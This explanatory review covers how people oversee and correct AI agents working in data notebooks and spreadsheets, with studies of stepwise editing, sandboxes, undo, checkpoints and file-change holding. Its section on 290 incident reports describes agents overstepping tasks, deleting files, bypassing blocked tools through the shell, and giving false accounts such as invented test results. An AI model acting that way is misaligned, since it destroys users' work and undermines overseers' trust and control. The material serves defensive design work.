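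Agents could also write reports that are easier to check. Yang and colleagues recommend that an agent claiming success state what it checked, under what conditions, and what remains unverified. They haven't tested whether such reports improve users' decisions. In the lamp notebook, the agent would replace "Fixed the price cell" with "The price cell now runs without an error. It has run twice since the table was loaded, and the lamp's price has gone from 100 to 121. I have not checked whether 121 is the intended price." The software should fill in the number of runs and the prices from the notebook, because a model writing them itself could get them wrong.

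## Letting the user correct the work step by step

The owner can notice the mistake when a report gives the lamp's price as 121, but someone still has to correct it. In an ordinary chat, the owner describes the problem in a message, and the agent may then redo the whole analysis, including the parts that were right. Several research systems instead divide the work into steps, list the agent's assumptions in each one, and let the user change an assumption directly. The agent then redoes the work that the change affects.

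### An assumption about missing ages

Suppose the lamp shop's owner asks an agent for the average spending per customer, both overall and by age group. The shop has 1,000 customers, 200 of them with no recorded age. The agent divides the job into five steps:

1. Load the customer table.
2. Remove customers who have no age, assuming that the analysis can't use them.
3. Add up each customer's orders from a separate order file.
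4. Join these totals to the customer table.
5. Calculate the averages.

It reports that customers under 40 spend 60 on average, older customers spend 100, and customers overall spend 80. The owner reads the assumption in step 2 and knows it is wrong, because the 200 customers are hotels, which have accounts but no age. The hotels spend 500 on average. The owner changes the assumption to "keep customers without an age as a separate group". The agent redoes steps 2, 4 and 5, and the overall average rises to 164. Step 3 doesn't use the customer table, so its totals don't change.

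| Treatment of missing ages | Under 40 | 40 and over | No age | All customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the customers | 60 | 100 | – | 80 |
| Keep them as a separate group | 60 | 100 | 500 | 164 |
| Fill in the average age, 43 | 60 | 233 | – | 164 |

As with the products that had no price, the right choice depends on what the owner wants to know. Dropping the hotels doesn't harm a comparison of age groups, but it halves the overall average. Filling in the average age, a common treatment for missing values, records 200 hotels as 43-year-old people.

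The owner can correct such an assumption only if the agent lists it and the owner reads it.

### Stepwise, phasewise and conversational designs

People already try to correct an AI's assumptions by chat, with some difficulty. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues (2024) first watched 15 people analyze data using ChatGPT and a plugin that ran its code in a notebook. Of the participants' 301 prompts, 36 corrected an assumption or a misunderstanding. Replies averaged 24 lines of code, and people lost track of the assumptions as these accumulated. There was no undo button, so one participant typed a request to "undo the last step".

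The researchers then built three systems on the same language model, GPT-4 Turbo. The stepwise system works on one small goal at a time, such as cleaning the customer table. It shows its assumptions for that goal, lets the user edit them, then writes and runs the code before proposing the next goal. The phasewise system covers the whole task in three phases: assumptions about each relevant column and the desired result, then a plan, then all the code. The user can edit the output of each phase before the next begins. In the lamp shop's analysis, this system would list the assumption about missing ages under the age column, where the owner could also look up the column's statistics.

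The third system, called conversational, served as the comparison. It also listed its assumptions, but users couldn't edit them. It immediately wrote and ran code for the whole task, and users had to correct it with follow-up messages.

Eighteen people who knew Python and regularly analyzed data used all three systems, for two tasks each. The researchers had chosen and altered the data so that the AI would need help, and it failed every task in ten trial runs on each system. In one task, it had to find popular television dramas with a single genre. It counted "Unknown" as a genre and kept some absurdly high vote counts.

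| Measure | Conversational | Stepwise | Phasewise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks not solved in 15 minutes (out of 36) | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Hints needed about remaining errors | 13 | 8 | 10 |
| Average time | 543 s | 588 s | 658 s |

None of these differences is large enough to show that one system was better. Participants felt more in control with the stepwise and phasewise systems than with the conversational one, and found it easier to verify results and to step in when something went wrong. But they didn't rate steering as easier overall, and the phasewise system overwhelmed them with information more than the conversational one.

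Nearly all the tasks ended in success, partly because the researchers helped. In 31 of the 108 attempts, the participant said the result was correct when an error remained, and the researcher then gave a hint. Outside a laboratory, those participants would have left with a wrong answer.

It is also hard to tell how much of the added sense of control came from editable assumptions, because the stepwise and phasewise systems also let people edit the code and ask side questions about the data, and the conversational one didn't. Participants asked 82 side questions, mostly to understand the data, and many were frustrated that they couldn't fix a line of code themselves in the conversational system. Still, being able to edit an assumption may change how people read it. One participant said that when they couldn't edit the assumptions, they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical".

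Five participants sometimes preferred to steer by chat. One knew how a message would affect the AI but couldn't predict the effect of editing an assumption.

### PISTA, a spreadsheet agent that waits

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to PISTA, an agent that works in a panel beside a Microsoft Excel sheet. As in a notebook with a live kernel, the agent changes the owner's working data, and later calculations build on those changes.

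The researchers began with a simpler version that paused after every step so the user could correct it. Eight people used it to work out what a food warehouse needed to reorder. They liked following the work in steps, but five hesitated to correct anything because they couldn't predict how a change would affect later steps, and they had no way to go back. Three wanted to ask the agent why it had made a choice. The software highlighted every cell that changed, but four participants said this didn't show how the agent had calculated the values. All eight wanted a "second pair of eyes" to suggest what they should question.

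PISTA's final design addresses these complaints. Before starting, PISTA shows the planned actions and an editable list of decisions, such as how to handle missing values. It then pauses whenever it changes data or a formula, or makes a decision that affects later steps. It groups the smaller operations needed for each change into one step. At each pause, the panel explains what the agent did and why, and shows the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills. If one lookup formula fills 500 cells, the user can check the formula instead of the 500 values.

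The user can continue, ask a question or edit the step, and PISTA suggests questions and edits. An edit applies only to the current step. If later steps depend on what the edit changed, PISTA regenerates all of them in a new branch. The user can switch between this branch and the original to compare results. The lamp shop's owner would have one branch with an overall average of 80 and another with 164.

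Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, then did one task with PISTA and one with the same agent without any of these features. That version made its changes directly and wrote a summary afterwards. In one task, participants priced orders with a formula, summarized the costs and colored the cells by rule. In the other, they calculated expected revenue and removed duplicates that differed only in capitalization. Each task had five requirements and was meant to take at most 15 minutes.

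| Measure | PISTA | Stripped version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements met | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Problems detected per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Coded points in participants' explanations | 4.38 | 2.94 |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 |

After each task, participants explained aloud what the agent had done and why. The researchers counted how often participants mentioned a step or its outcome, how a change worked, a formula, a mistake or a specific cell. Explanations given after using PISTA contained about 50% more of these mentions than the other explanations, and the difference is probably not due to chance.

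Prompts were less than half as long with PISTA as with the stripped version, because users correcting a specific step don't need to restate the background. One participant using the stripped version wrote a long message describing the columns, the price sheet and the blank cells. With PISTA, the same person asked it to "apply the final price point formula for order 1 - 7". People also sent fewer prompts with PISTA, but the size of the reduction is unclear because the paper gives the average as both 3.18 and 2.19, compared with 4.00 for the stripped version.

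Participants felt more in control with PISTA, and 12 of the 16 felt more ownership of the finished sheet. Fifteen used branches, but only six used the display of formulas and cell ranges.

### Does oversight require taking part?

Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight of agents in this kind of work requires people to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, and that better ways of reviewing finished work are not enough.

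Their experiment can't establish this, because the stripped version gave people little more than a summary for reviewing finished work. PISTA added pauses, explanations, visible formulas, suggested questions, local edits and branches all at once, and most of these could also help someone after the agent has finished. A fairer test would include a third version that ran without stopping and then presented the same steps, explanations and branches for review. If people did as well with that version as with PISTA, the pauses wouldn't be necessary.

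The results for success don't support the claim either. People met about half the requirements with both versions. The study had 16 participants and their scores varied widely, so it could easily have missed a real improvement or decline of 15 percentage points with PISTA. Participants detected slightly more problems with PISTA, but the count includes problems that the software pointed out. Several participants said the list of decisions flagged things they would have missed, but such a list could also accompany a finished result.

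The richer explanations are better evidence that people learned something from going through the steps. But PISTA had shown them explanations and formulas throughout, so some may have just repeated what they had read, which is easier than noticing that an explanation is wrong.

Participants trusted PISTA more, and Sabouri and colleagues present this trust as the result of checking its work. But one participant trusted it enough that they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". That is worrying because the finished sheets met only about half the requirements. It also resembles the false confidence that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found with their checklist of green ticks.

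Kazemitabaar and colleagues also found that users had more control but no more success, yet they drew a nearly opposite lesson. Many of their participants wanted to see a result before correcting anything, and one said they "just want to see the result first and then trim it". The researchers suggest that a tool first attempt the whole task without interruption, then offer many places to inspect and correct it. The lamp shop's owner might find this easier too. They know how much the hotels spend, so an overall average of 80 would look odd to them, but before seeing a result they might not notice the line about dropping missing ages.

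A weaker version of the claim is reasonable. People who are responsible for a spreadsheet or notebook need to know how it works, and going through it step by step seems to help. As with confirmation points, their involvement matters most before slow or irreversible steps. But someone who takes part in every decision can still approve a bad one.

### Plans that look right

A plan lets the user correct the agent early, provided they can tell that something is wrong with the plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. An assistant running on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm or booking a flight, and then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the six plans had flaws.

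Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and change each action as the assistant carried it out, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right outcome.

In one task, the user wanted to make two currency exchanges, and the plan put both in a single step. The assistant could take only one action per step, so it always skipped one of the exchanges. Among the people who couldn't edit this plan, about 84% trusted it, although it never worked. Letting people edit it helped a little, and about 12% of them ended up with both exchanges done. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

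Editing also damaged correct plans. The alarm task started with a correct plan, and the assistant got the right result about 92% of the time when people left the plan alone, but only about 78% of the time when they could edit it. Across all the tasks, being able to edit the plan didn't make people better at telling good plans from bad ones.

Checking each action helped in one case, where the assistant had a correct plan for a trip to Japan but usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. It got about 5% of the trips right when it ran alone and about 22% when people could step in. Because the mistake was in the action, people could not have caught it by reviewing the plan in advance. This gives some support for pausing during the work, although more than three-quarters of the trips still came out wrong even with people stepping in.

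The participants were less likely to spot a flaw than a notebook's owner would be, because they were planning imaginary errands and the fault in the currency plan broke a software rule they had just learned in a tutorial. The study's general measure of misplaced trust is also harsh, because it counted people as wrong for trusting a flawed plan to repay a credit card, even though the assistant got that task right about three-quarters of the time without any edits to the plan.

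### How large a step should be

In the spending analysis, a step called "clean the customer data" might remove stray spaces, merge duplicate accounts and drop 200 customers. An owner who approves all of this as one step may never learn about the dropped customers. If the agent makes each operation a separate step, the owner has to read about stray spaces first and may be skimming by the time they reach the dropped customers. People who tried the first version of PISTA said that steps that were too small felt wordy and interrupted them, while large ones were hard to interpret and check.

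PISTA's rule for pausing is a sensible compromise, but it could stop the agent for something as trivial as removing stray spaces, since that also changes the data. Its other condition, a decision that affects later steps, depends on the agent recognizing that it has made a decision. It might be better to give a separate step to any choice that the owner could reasonably make differently. Removing stray spaces can then be grouped with other routine cleanup, while handling the missing ages gets its own step. Calculations of when to pause, such as the one by Zhou and colleagues, can account for running time but don't identify these choices.

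Small steps can also hide what comes next. Four participants criticized this in Kazemitabaar and colleagues' stepwise system, though the system made it easier to focus on one thing and think of unusual cases. An owner who must decide about the missing ages straight away doesn't yet know that the decision will move the overall average from 80 to 164. Showing an outline of the whole plan and expanding one step at a time would reduce this problem.

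The right step size also depends on the user and the situation, so some designs let the user choose it. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu et al., 2024) describes a document editor for researchers that borrows its controls from notebooks. The user and an agent share a plan for searching and summarizing scientific papers. The user can run one step at a time, run everything, or switch between the two partway through. In a study with 16 researchers, some ran single steps so that an early mistake wouldn't spoil later steps. Others let the agent continue because they knew they could go back and change a step.

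Unlike the other systems here, Cocoa also lets the user assign a step to themselves. The agent stops at that step and waits for the user's contribution. The lamp shop's owner could take "decide what to do about missing ages" and leave the loading, adding and joining to the agent. The owner would then have to make that choice instead of approving the agent's.

In the study sessions, most participants gave every step to the agent, some because they were short of time and others out of curiosity about what it could do. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and kept more steps for themselves, such as strategic decisions, close reading and developing arguments. Seven volunteers are too few to show that this is typical, but the change suggests that short experiments may underestimate how much of the work people want to do themselves.

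In the study sessions, participants rated Cocoa easier to steer than a chat window with the same agent (median 4 out of 5, versus 3), but rated the two equally useful. So this study, too, found a greater sense of control without a clear improvement in the results.

### What happens to the later steps

Ideally, an edit to step 2 of the spending analysis would leave step 3 unchanged. The systems that Kazemitabaar and colleagues built instead regenerated everything below the edited assumption. If the owner had already corrected the age groups in step 5, going back to change step 2 would discard that correction. One participant found that the system "forgot about" an earlier edit. The old version remained in a separate tab, but the new one didn't include the correction.

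Some participants therefore avoided changing early assumptions, even when that was the natural place to fix a problem. Another participant worried about having to "read everything every time" they made a small change. One suggested that the software just highlight the later parts that an edit had made invalid, so that the user could decide what to redo.

PISTA's branches protect the original work, but the later steps in the new branch are also new, so the user has to check them again. Cocoa looks for steps that no longer make sense after an edit and replaces them. Some of its users wished it had kept the old steps, because their results were still useful.

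The agent may also fail to follow the edited assumption. Kazemitabaar and colleagues saw cases in which the language model seemed to ignore the change when it wrote the code. The owner might replace "drop" with "keep as a separate group" and still get an average of 80.

Changing the code directly avoids this risk, and *WaitGPT* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) made that possible for people who don't want to read code. As a data analysis agent writes code, WaitGPT draws it as a diagram. Each box is an operation, such as a filter or a join, with its settings shown in editable fields. When the user changes a setting, the software updates the code and can rerun it without asking the model to rewrite it. Small pictures of the tables move along the diagram and shrink when rows disappear. The lamp shop's owner would see the customer table lose a fifth of its rows at the filter and could change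 the filter there.

Twelve graduate students judged whether the AI's code was correct, using WaitGPT's diagram for some tasks and an ordinary code display for others. In the six tasks where the code was wrong, they judged correctly in 24 of 36 attempts with the diagram and 21 of 36 with the code display. A difference this small could be chance, but 10 of the 12 students said the diagram made them more confident in the results.

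The diagram seems to have helped most when the mistake was visible in the data, such as numbers the code had sorted as text. It did not help with a task about the highest-paid current employees, where the code did not exclude people on leave. Four of six people got this task right with the diagram, and five of six with the code. A diagram of what the code does has no box for a step the agent left out, but a written list of assumptions might include "everyone in the table is currently working".

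A diagram like the one in Bai and colleagues' BobFlow could also help the software redo only the necessary steps, because the diagram already records which results each step uses. In an ordinary notebook, the software would have to work this out from the code, and could miss cells like the one that raises the lamp's price.

Even then, the agent needs the right data to start from. If step 2 overwrote the customer table, correcting the filter won't bring back the 200 hotels unless the agent also reloads the file. WaitGPT keeps a copy of the working data for each piece of code, so the user can change a step and rerun it.

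## Limiting and undoing the agent's changes

A saved copy of the data lets a user redo one step of an analysis, but an agent can also delete a file, rewrite a cell someone is typing in, or put wrong prices on a website. Software can block these actions regardless of the model's output. Without a block, the user has to rely on the model to follow instructions, and on being able to undo the damage if it doesn't.

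### What went wrong in 290 reports

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files, posted between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, and more than half concerned Claude Code or Codex. In 158 of them, an agent had done actual harm. Another 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing harm.

In the 207 reports of harm or attacks, agents had written to files they shouldn't have in 44%, deleted files in 39% and leaked secrets such as passwords in 17%. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project's own folder. Where a report showed whether the user could recover, the loss was permanent in 40% of cases and took substantial work to repair in another 29%.

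Of the reports that recorded how the agent reacted after causing harm, 68% described it carrying on as if nothing had happened, and 11% described it giving a false account, such as invented test results. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports that covered when they noticed it. The true share is probably lower, because people can't report damage they haven't noticed.

Mistakes by the model contributed to 168 of the 290 reports. Some agents pursued the wrong goal, such as deleting files that the user wanted to archive. One tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home folder, because `~` is also shorthand for that folder. In 50 reports, the agent understood the task but went beyond it. One agent deleted all the project's code when the user had asked it to delete only the files it had created.

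The researchers labeled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels. The reports show how existing protections failed, and several of those failures would also affect notebooks. The counts can't be used to estimate how often agents damage files, because people post about disasters and rarely about ordinary sessions.

### Limits that the software enforces

The narrowest limit lets the agent edit only the code that the owner has selected, as one participant in the Datalore study wanted. If the owner of the lamp notebook selects the price cell, the software rejects any edit to the cell that loads the table. The owner then knows where to find every edit, but the mistake may be in another cell. When the price cell crashes because a supplier writes 99,50 with a comma, the proper repair is in the loading cell, and an agent confined to the price cell can only work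 around the problem. The limit also covers only the text of the code, so one line in the selected cell can still change any variable in the kernel.

Locking the cell in use would address another Datalore complaint, that cells changed while their owner was working on them. The software blocks the agent's edits to a cell while the owner's cursor is in it, so the owner can't lose what they are typing. The agent has to wait or work elsewhere, and the lock needs to expire if the owner steps away with the cursor still in the cell. The lock doesn't protect the table that the cell uses, so the owner could finish typing a correct formula, run it on a table the agent has just changed, and get a wrong answer.

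If the agent works in a copy of the notebook with its own kernel, the owner's text and variables stay unchanged until the owner accepts the result. But a new kernel starts empty, so the software has to copy the variables or rerun the cells, which could take many minutes. If the owner keeps working in the meantime, someone has to combine the two versions. Both kernels also read and write the same files unless the software copies those too.

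A scratchpad avoids the wait. *Agentic data science* describes how an agent in marimo can use one to test small operations in the running notebook. The agent works with live variables, so a test that raises the prices in the existing table would probably raise them for the owner too, unless the agent copied the table first.

Making data read-only prevents some of the most permanent losses. The lamp shop's owner could give the agent a database account that can look up orders but not change them. The database then rejects any change to an order through that account, whether it comes from Python or another program. A read-only mark on a file is weaker if the agent runs under the owner's account, because the agent can usually remove the mark. Making the file read-only also doesn't protect the copy of the table that a cell has loaded into memory. The agent still needs somewhere else to save its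 results.

A sandbox limits what the agent's code can reach, but Zhong and colleagues found sandbox problems in 41 reports. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate work, such as running tests or using a graphics processor. The software then offered to rerun the command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers pushed users to turn the sandbox off. Other sandboxes still let the agent delete any file it had permission to change. Of the six coding agents the researchers compared, only Codex and Cursor turned a sandbox on by default, and both could fall back to running without one.

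A sandbox is a better limit than a list of forbidden commands. In 52 reports, a filter checked a command's text instead of its effect. Blocking `rm`, the usual command for deleting a file, doesn't block Python's `os.remove`, which does the same thing. Command filters are therefore particularly weak in notebooks, where agents mostly write Python.

Caps on steps or time stop an agent that isn't making progress, as the Datalore agent's limits of 15 rounds and 15 minutes did. They also limit how much the owner has to read. If each action takes 25 seconds to read, a cap of five actions limits the reading to about two minutes. But a cap may stop the agent partway through a change, such as when it has renamed a column in only three of the five cells that use that column. A time limit that interrupts a running cell can also leave the kernel half-updated. Caps do little to limit the worst damage,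 because an agent can delete a folder in one step.

Owners need to be able to loosen a limit without removing it. One person in the reports turned off Cursor's protection against deletion so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. A temporary exception for the folder with the duplicates would have allowed the cleanup and protected everything else.

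### What developers ask of their models

Software rules can't easily express "use the price before tax", so owners also depend on the model's judgment. AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should use that judgment. OpenAI updated its version, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models that take more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

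Much of the guidance that matters for notebooks concerns side effects, which are changes an agent makes beyond what the task requires. If a notebook owner asks for a chart and the agent deletes rows from a shared table to draw it, the deletion is a side effect. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the real world.

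Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, noted that the October version moved the principle that models should control and communicate side effects from root level, which is reserved for OpenAI's own rules, to user level. Users can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regretted the change, though it may make little practical difference because of what users could already authorize.

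Another rule about side effects, set at root level, is that a model should treat them as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. So an agent about to upload prices to an address containing the word "test" should still assume that customers may see them. Mowshowitz found it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since intended effects can be just as real.

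The Spec also covers requests that an agent might misunderstand. In the version from the previous October, OpenAI (2025) told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and to ask questions where appropriate, as with the choice between the lamp shop's two price columns. The new version adds that a model should check with the person when it expects they might not endorse their own request on reflection. The model can raise something the person has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of their decision as their actual decision. For example, an agent that finds 200 customers without an age can point out that they are all hotels, but it shouldn't drop them on the prediction that the owner would agree.

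Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, describes a new section on human oversight, under which models should remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. If the owner presses stop while an agent is renaming a column, the agent should report which cells it has already changed and leave the rest alone. Mowshowitz also notes a new rule against getting around a restriction by delegating the task or acting indirectly.

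In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, a 37-page document about keeping people in control of very capable AI. It is intended to guide the development of models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, likened it to a constitution for the company's future models (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). The draft ranks human control above finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Models must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

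The rules against workarounds address a weakness that is common in the file reports. In 77 of them, an agent could use the shell to do something that its built-in tools prohibited, such as reading a blocked file with the command `cat`. Under either company's rule, an agent that can't read the supplier's file should tell the owner, even if it knows another way to read it.

Models don't always follow such rules. Cornelißen quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Zhong and colleagues also counted 56 reports in which the model didn't follow a user's explicit instruction. In 38 of them the model ignored the instruction, and in 28 the software had removed it from the model's context while shortening a long session (some reports involved both). Even a better model can't follow a rule it no longer receives, so in a long session it is safer to have software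 protect the price file.

OpenAI has measured compliance with the Model Spec as a whole, and reports that its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. The company has since released newer models. The score also covers honesty, sensitive situations and the general quality of the work, so a model could score well and still often change more than the user asked.

Other figures are more relevant, but none measures how often agents make unrequested changes. The 50 reports of agents exceeding their task are a count of complaints. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers gave excessive changes as a reason for stepping in, so many developers have met the problem, but the survey doesn't show how often each of them meets it. To measure the rate, researchers would have to sample ordinary sessions and count the changes that nobody requested, including those that users never noticed.

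Written guidance may also be least helpful where the limits of a request are unclear. Mowshowitz mainly criticizes the new Spec because many of its examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A request to "fix the price cell" is difficult because the agent may need to change the loading cell, and the owner may have other work that depends on it. A sensible agent would explain the problem and ask before editing that cell, but a model trained mostly on obvious cases might not recognize that it has a choice to make.

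### What an undo button restores

Undo is harder in a notebook than in a text document, where only the text has to be restored. A notebook also has variables in the kernel, and its code can change files and remote systems.

Undoing an agent's edit to a notebook can leave the effects of running it in the kernel. Suppose an agent adds and runs a cell that raises every price by 10%, so a lamp's price goes from 100 to 110. The owner doesn't want the increase and undoes the edit, which removes the cell. The price in the kernel is still 110, but the code that changed it is no longer visible. The increase is now hidden state, which makes it harder to find than if the owner had left the cell alone.

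Suppose the same cell also saved the table to `prices.csv` and uploaded it to the shop's website. If the owner restores the kernel's memory, the lamp is back at 100 in the notebook but still costs 110 in the file and on the website. Anyone who then loads the file will get the higher price again.

| What the owner does | Cell text | Kernel variables | Files | Remote databases and websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
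| Undoes an edit | Restored | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Restarts the kernel and reruns all cells | Unchanged | Rebuilt | May change again | May change again |
| Loads a kernel checkpoint | Restored if the owner chooses | Mostly restored | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Loads a file snapshot | Restored in the saved notebook | Unchanged | Restored | Unchanged |

Restarting the kernel and rerunning every cell also repeats whatever the cells do outside the notebook. If the upload cell is still there, the owner uploads the prices again. The rebuilt variables can also differ from the old ones if someone has since changed a file that the notebook reads. When the owner reloads `prices.csv`, the lamp's price would be 110, and a cell that raises the prices would bring it to 121.

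Whether the Undo button in Snowflake's notebook agent is enough depends on whether the agent has already run the cells. In one of Snowflake's examples, the agent drafts cells, the user clicks Keep, and the agent then runs them. Undo is enough before the run, because the cells haven't done anything yet. But Snowflake also describes the agent writing cells, running them and reading the output before it decides what to do next. If the user clicks Undo after such a run, it may remove the edit without reversing what the cells did.

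Snowflake describes Undo as a way to reject an edit and doesn't mention restoring variables or files, so users can't count on it to reverse the effects of a cell that has run. The company also advises users to have the agent restart the kernel and rerun the notebook from the top when results stop making sense, which suggests that Undo doesn't restore variables.

An undo button that restored only text would be less misleading if its label made that clear. After a cell has run, the label could read "Undo edit only", with a note that the cell changed `prices` and saved a file. The software would need to track those effects, but it wouldn't need to be able to reverse them.

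### Saving the kernel's memory

A checkpoint is a saved state to which the user can return. Kishu is a research system that makes checkpoints of a notebook's kernel, and Kishuboard is its visual interface. *Large-scale Evaluation of Notebook Checkpointing with AI Agents* (Fang, Chockchowwat and colleagues, 2025) explains that the system saves versions of both the code and the variables as cells run. Kishuboard shows these versions as a branching diagram, much like the branches that PISTA shows in a spreadsheet. The user can pick an earlier version and load its variables with or without its code.

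After the repair raises the lamp's price twice, the owner can load only the variables from before the price cell crashed. This resets the price to 100 and keeps the corrected code, so running the cell once gives 110. Loading the old code as well would bring back the typo.

An earlier study of Kishuboard had 20 students, half of whom used the tool. The students built models, tried alternatives, retrieved old variables and recovered from crashes, mostly by choosing from code the researchers had written. Fang and colleagues wanted to test many more situations, so their 2025 evaluation used AI agents instead of people. OpenAI's GPT-4o planned an analysis of passengers on the Titanic and wrote the code cell by cell. The software repeatedly returned to a random earlier cell and had the model continue differently. Ten sessions with 100 branches each produced 2,848 cells.

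The researchers then ran the same code in three ways. In the first, they restarted the kernel for every branch and reran the cells that branch needed. In the second, they kept using the same kernel, as people often do. In the third, they used Kishuboard to load the variables from the point where the branch began.

In sessions with heavy computation, Kishuboard took 23% less time on average than restarting, and in lighter sessions it took 15% less. The largest saving was 36%, or about ten minutes. Kishuboard was slightly slower in one session because the cells ran so quickly that rerunning them took less time than loading a checkpoint. These figures include only the time to run code and to save or load checkpoints, so they don't measure how much time a person would save.

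Continuing in the same kernel was fastest, but in 355 cases one branch wrongly used a variable that another had changed. In one session, a branch replaced a model's test data with a new sample. A later branch tested its model on that sample, which overlapped with the training data, so the reported accuracy was misleading. The code was valid, so Python reported no error. An agent that tries several repairs in the user's kernel can cause the same problem, and the user may never see the repairs it abandoned.

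The checkpoints took little space. Across three sessions, they totaled 56 MB with a 45 MB table of podcasts and 358 MB with a 450 MB version. They can be smaller than the original table because plain text often takes up more space than the same values in a compact format. But each session had only three branches, and an analysis that keeps creating large new tables would need far more space. Kishuboard also sometimes failed with the larger data because its storage couldn't accept any item larger than about 2 GB. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the software and think that dividing the data into smaller pieces would fix it. Until this is fixed, the tool may fail in the large notebooks where rerunning everything takes longest.

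The simulated sessions also differ from ordinary work. The agents returned to cells at random rather than for a reason, as a person would. People can give a new table its own name to avoid overwriting an old one, and few would try 100 branches in one kernel. The 355 mix-ups are therefore not a reliable measure of how often people make this mistake. The evaluation also didn't test whether someone who finds a wrong price can tell which of many versions was the last good one. An owner who hasn't followed the agent's work would probably find that difficult without a record of how the price changed.

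Some things in a kernel are hard to save. An open database connection depends on a server, so a saved connection may not work when the owner loads it. The owner may have to reconnect, and a cell that was halfway through a transfer may have to start over.

When a user and an agent share a kernel, restoring an earlier checkpoint can undo the user's work along with the agent's. Suppose the agent raises the prices in a table at 10:00, and the user corrects a product's name in the same table at 10:05. If the user then loads the version from 9:59, both changes disappear. To undo only the agent's change, the software would have to load the old table and reapply the user's correction. That is easy for a name but much harder if the user's later work used the raised prices. Frequent checkpoints don't solve this, because each one records the state of the whole kernel, with both parties' changes.

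### Holding file changes until the user agrees

Programmers often use Git, which stores earlier versions of files, to undo an agent's edits. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git tracks only selected files in a project, and users commonly exclude large files and secrets. They also note that an agent can delete Git's history, which is stored in an ordinary folder. The excluded large files often include a notebook's data.

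Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a layer between the agent and the computer's files. When an agent overwrites or deletes something, YoloFS holds the change in a separate area. The agent sees the new version, but the real files stay the same until the user reviews the changes and commits them, and only the user can commit.

YoloFS also saves a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can go back to an earlier snapshot and try something else. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes in its record, so the user can see them during the review.

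A snapshot cannot undo the agent's reading of a secret, so YoloFS asks the user when the agent tries to open a file that contains one. The answer can become a rule for that file or folder, such as "allow", "read-only" or "deny". The rule applies to every program that the agent runs inside YoloFS, so a rule that blocks deletion stops both `rm` and `os.remove`.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 small programming tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one task, a code formatter also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user before proceeding in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight.

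In the remaining three tasks, the agent saw the changes and considered them normal. One script copied a project's source files to a new location and then deleted the originals, which the agent took for an ordinary part of publishing software. YoloFS still held the changes, so a user could have rejected them. But no people took part, and the experiments on silent defects suggest that some users would also have accepted the changes.

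A second test used 112 routine file operations, such as copying or renaming. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it. It needed an average of 0.4 user decisions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, because work inside the project no longer required permission. Codex also averaged 0.4 with its own sandbox. A program approved every request, so the test measures how often each system interrupts its user but not whether the user makes good decisions.

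YoloFS controls only the commands it starts, so an agent that sends code to a notebook kernel already running elsewhere would bypass it. To prevent this, the owner would have to start the kernel inside YoloFS. YoloFS would then hold file changes from every cell, including cells the owner runs by hand.

Undo would also have to restore files and memory together. If the owner rejects the new `prices.csv`, the lamp price in the file returns to 100, but the kernel may still hold 121. The next cell that saves the table would then write 121 back to the file. A notebook could avoid this by saving a kernel checkpoint and a file snapshot after each cell and always restoring them together.

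Remote systems need their own protection. Many databases can group changes into a transaction, which takes effect only when someone commits it. An agent could prepare its changes to the shop's orders and leave them uncommitted until the owner has reviewed them. Other users may have to wait for the affected orders during the review, so this suits a review of a few minutes better than an overnight one.

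The shop's website offers no such pause once new prices are public, and telling the agent to ask before uploading helps only if it follows the instruction. It is safer to keep the website's password out of the notebook and any other file the agent can read, so that the owner has to do the upload.
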